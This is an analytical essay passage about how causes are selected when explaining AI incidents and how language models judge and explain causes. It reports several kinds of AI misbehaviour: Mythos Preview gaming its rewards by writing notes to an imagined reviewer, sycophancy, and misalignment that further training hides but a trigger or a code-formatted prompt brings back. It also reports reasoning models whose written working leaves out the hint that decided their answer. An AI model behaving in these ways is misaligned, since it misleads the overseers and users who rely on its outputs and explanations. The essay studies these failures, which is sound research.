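| Claude's access to real systems | Open internet connection, misleading prompt, too little monitoring | Two alignment failures, possibly flawed training exercises | How much each condition contributed |

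All three first accounts gave more weight to a recent or local mistake than to any lasting property of the model. Investigators often stop at a cause they know how to fix, and each company could fix these mistakes quickly. A company also has a commercial reason to blame a faulty update or a badly configured test, because customers will go on using the model. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless published longer lists of causes that made them look worse.

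### What reversing the latest change leaves behind

The best argument for calling the latest change the cause is that people can reverse it quickly. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Pretraining a new model would have taken far longer. In Collingwood's practical sense of "cause", the update was therefore the right cause to name that weekend.

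Reversing a change is also an intervention, so it tests the explanation. If the flattery stops when the old version returns, the update was necessary for it in those circumstances. But the reversal doesn't test the other necessary conditions, which are present with or without the update.

This does little harm if only that one change could have completed the set, but more if others could too. If the model's training was also necessary, a differently worded instruction could produce similar posts even after Grok's outdated instructions are removed, just as the patient with the weak immune system could catch another infection.

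Correcting a model with more training can hide a standing condition instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 harmless conversations for the same purpose, and their version of GPT-4o also gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted like a piece of code, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate is low, but a developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have thought the problem was gone.

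Mixing in harmless examples from the start had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When they told the model they were bored on a road trip, none of its answers were misaligned, but 8.7% were when they changed "road" to "fishing". Someone who saw only the second prompt might well blame the word "fishing", which was the last thing to change.

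Restoring an earlier copy of a model's weights removes an unwanted behaviour more thoroughly than further training does, because it removes everything the model has learned since that copy was saved. But it doesn't remove the reason the model learned the behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that it was gaming its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic also changed the training exercises before continuing, since the old ones could have taught the model the same habits again.

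## Explanations for people, and explanations that models write

A company that explains an incident picks a few conditions out of many, and some researchers think AI systems should explain their own decisions in the same way. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew four lessons for people who design such explanations:

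- Explanations are contrastive, so they need the right foil.
- People rarely expect the complete cause. They select one or two causes, and the selection is biased.
- Causes matter more than probabilities. The likeliest explanation isn't always the best one for the listener.
- Explanations are social, so the explainer should fit them to what the listener believes, as in the conversational accounts of Hilton and of Harding and colleagues.

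Miller rightly complains that most designers rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He also hopes that better explanations will lead people to trust AI systems, but an explanation can increase people's trust even when they learn little from it.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan if the applicant earns less than £30,000 or has missed a payment in the past year. An applicant earns £28,000 and has missed a payment, and the bank tells her her income was too low. The explanation is short, true and contrastive, since successful applicants earn more. She finds a better-paid job and applies again the next month, but the model still refuses her. Either condition was enough for a refusal, so naming only one misled her about what would change the decision.

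Asking users to predict what a system will do next is a better test of an explanation than asking whether they like it. Hase and Bansal did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Only some kinds of explanation improved people's predictions, and people's ratings did not show which ones had helped. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Neither tested Miller's proposals as a whole, but both suggest that user satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

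### Whether models pick the causes that people pick

People also ask language models to explain events in the world, so it matters which causes the models select. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 stories from 20 papers on causal judgment. In one, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks. The question is whether Billy caused it to break.

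For each story, the researchers asked 25 people a yes-or-no question like this. They counted the human answer as "yes" if more than 60% agreed, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. GPT-4 came closest, matching the human answer on 43.1% of the stories. That is a modest result, because always answering "no" would have matched on 34.7%.

To find out where models and people differed, Nie and colleagues coded each story for six factors: causal structure, what the agent knew, the type of norm, whether the event was normal, whether it was an action or an omission, and whether it came early or late. They compared the average answers to stories with and without each feature. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" when the event was abnormal. This effect was larger for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and absent in the smallest models. Like people, GPT-4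 gave more weight to broken rules than to unusual events, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the opposite.

So the study tested abnormality separately. It also coded timing, but the researchers discuss no result for it, and averaging across stories could easily hide an effect. People's preference for earlier or later events reverses with the causal structure. If a model's did too, it might give late events 20 points more when the outcome needed both events and 20 points less when either was enough. An even mixture of such stories would then show no preference. A proper test would vary order and structure together, as Henne and colleagues did with people.

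de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, studied a related cue, whether an earlier event is still going on. In one story Rob does the dishes, Alisha then arranges some flowers, and later there is a loud noise. Rob is a likelier culprit if he "was washing" the dishes than if he "washed" them. Models often missed the distinction. When a story had Lena running down the stairs, people agreed 71% of the time that she was not yet downstairs, while the seven models agreed only 18% of the time. But the two possible causes always came in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether models favor late events as such.

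### Giving a model the rules

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tried to write the human pattern down as rules. Their system, called AC-Reason in an earlier version, has a language model list the events in a story and their order. The model then labels whether each event was necessary, sufficient, a breach of a norm, or intended. It also labels whether the event was an *actual cause*, meaning roughly that the outcome depended on it once certain other facts are held fixed. Suzy's rock was an actual cause of the bottle breaking, even though Billy's would have broken it anyway.

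Fixed rules turn the labels into an answer:

- An event that was both necessary and sufficient is a cause.
- If several events were each sufficient, the earliest is the cause. If they happened together, the one with most responsibility is.
- If an event was an actual cause but not sufficient, it counts as "the cause" if it broke a norm or someone intended it. Otherwise the model compares the events by their order in time.
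- Anything else is not a cause.

On a standard set of 187 questions about causes and intentions, the rules raised GPT-4's score from 66.84% to 75.51%. The average person scores 69.60%, but this comparison can make the system look better at reasoning than it may be. The "right" answer is whatever most people said, so if people split 51 to 49 on a question, nearly half of them are marked wrong. A system can therefore beat the average person by predicting the majority view, without reasoning any better.

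Zhang and colleagues also built a larger test of 1,093 stories, on which the rules raised GPT-4's score from 63.77% to 71.82%. GPT-4o wrote 930 of these stories by changing the setting of earlier ones, and the researchers kept the earlier answers. When four people tried 100 stories from the test, they matched its answers only 65.75% of the time on average. The researchers also used the rules to check that each new story's labels led to its answer, so a model that labels the events correctly will do well almost automatically. The test can show how well a model labels events, but not whether the rules predict what people would say about a new kind of case.

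The reasons the system writes can also be worse than its verdicts. In a version of the login story, Zoe logs in at 9:00 against company policy and Alice follows at 9:30. In the model's explanation, Zoe is more responsible because she broke the policy and because her login "happens first". People also tended to name a rule-breaker who logged in first, but they did so *despite* the order. In the model's explanation of another story, about a man who slips and knocks over a lamp, the slip is the cause because it came *later* than the other events. The two explanations use order in opposite ways, but someone who read only one would assume the model was applying a consistent principle.

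### Conditions that nobody mentioned

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared answers from more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those of 48 students. They asked both groups how probable one cause was, given the effect and what had happened to the other cause, but did not ask either group to select a cause.

In the shared office example, suppose two colleagues each come in on half of all days, and the lights are on. If one colleague is out, the other must be in, but if one is in, the chance that the other is in is only 50%. The estimate for the second colleague should therefore shift by 50 points depending on whether the first is in. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. Most models' estimates shifted strongly, while the students' shifted by only about 10 points.

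The small shift, which psychologists usually count as a human error, can be correct if something else could have left the lights on. Suppose the cleaners leave them on half the time. Then, if one colleague is out, the chance that the other is in is 67% rather than 100%, and the shift is only 17 points. Dettki and colleagues found that people answered as if unmentioned factors could also produce the effect, whereas most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. The models' reasoning is therefore tidier when the prompt lists everything relevant, but this is a drawback when someone wants an explanation and the important background condition is one nobody thought to include.

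Models may also differ from people in how they use imagined alternatives. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues had three models divide responsibility among agents who worked on a task together. The models mostly based their judgments on how much each agent had done. People also considered how hard the agents had tried and how hard they could have tried. If people select causes partly by imagining what could have gone differently, a model whose judgments depend only on what happened will sometimes select different causes.

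### How a model accounts for its own answer

A story gives a model and its readers the same facts, but when the model explains its own answer, most readers can't see what the explanation is supposed to describe.

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added the numbers, it instead described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The model could learn to describe addition this way from what people have written about it, but nothing in its training required it to add that way itself.

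The intervention that changed the answer from 95 to 98 does not show which method the model used. The school method would also give 98, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Interventions on the rough-size features are better evidence. If the model added column by column, it would not use a rough size, so disturbing those features should not affect the answer.

Anthropic researchers looked for omissions more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. The researchers gave two of them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular option. When the hint switched a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the working mentioned using the hint. On average, it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

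Mill's excuses for leaving out a condition don't work well here. Someone who reads the working wants to know why the model chose this answer, and the hint made the difference between its answers to the two versions of the question. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission either, because working that left out the hint was longer on average than working that mentioned it.

### Leaving out a cause and naming a false one

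Every explanation leaves out some causes, and it can still be true without them. But if it names something that was not a cause, it is false, however complete it looks. Readers can ask for the missing causes, but asking for more detail about a false explanation may only produce more false detail.

The working in the hint experiment may have had one fault or both. Suppose a model is given a hint that the answer to a medical question is B, and it justifies B by citing the patient's fever. If the fever also mattered, the explanation is true but incomplete. If the model would have chosen B for a patient with no fever, the fever is a reason it supplied for an answer it had reached in some other way. Comparing runs with and without the hint shows that the hint mattered, but not whether the fever did. For that, the researchers would also have to remove the fever from the question:

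| Does removing the fever change the answer? | Does removing the hint change it? | What to conclude about "B, because of the fever" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True, and the hint was not needed |
| Yes | Yes | True, but leaves out the hint |
| No | Yes | Probably names a false cause |
| No | No | Undecided |

In the last row, the fever and the hint may each have been enough for B, or neither may have mattered. Removing both together would help distinguish these cases. The third row includes "probably" because the patient's other symptoms could compensate for removing the fever, as backup heads do for a removed head in a network. Because a model's answer can vary between runs, each cell needs many runs.

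Even when nobody can rerun an event, other evidence can show that a proposed cause is false. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to find the news behind price changes in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. When the price of a bet that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from $0.320 to $0.225, the system attributed most of the drop to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. It often attributed changes in other Ethereum bets to the same article, whether their prices had risen or fallen. The article doesn't explain changes in either direction, because the system would use it to account for a rise as readily as a fall.

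In another case, the price of a bet that the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates climbed from $0.690 to $0.844, and the system named an article about whether the bank would do so as the cause. This explanation is much more plausible, because the article came out before the price rose and dealt with the decision people were betting on. It could still be wrong if traders were reacting to something else that day.

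Models can also infer a causal link that the data don't support. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave three models cases in which an outcome was just as common without the supposed cause as with it. The correct causal rating was 0, but the median rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are older models, and the errors concern general causal links rather than single events. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says there has been too little research on why models produce false causal relations.

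Checking a model's explanation against known facts catches the most obvious fabrications. Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain their answers to ten causal stories on which each model had disagreed with people. The smallest model got the facts of the story wrong in eight of its ten explanations, for example by attributing one character's act to another. GPT-4 got the facts right in all ten, so its disagreements with people seem to have been real differences in causal selection. But an explanation can report every fact correctly and still misstate which of them affected the model's answer.

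The woman who applied for the loan can find this out without seeing inside the bank's model, by asking the bank to rerun her application with a higher income and everything else unchanged. The model would still refuse her, so she would know to ask what else was preventing approval before she changed jobs.
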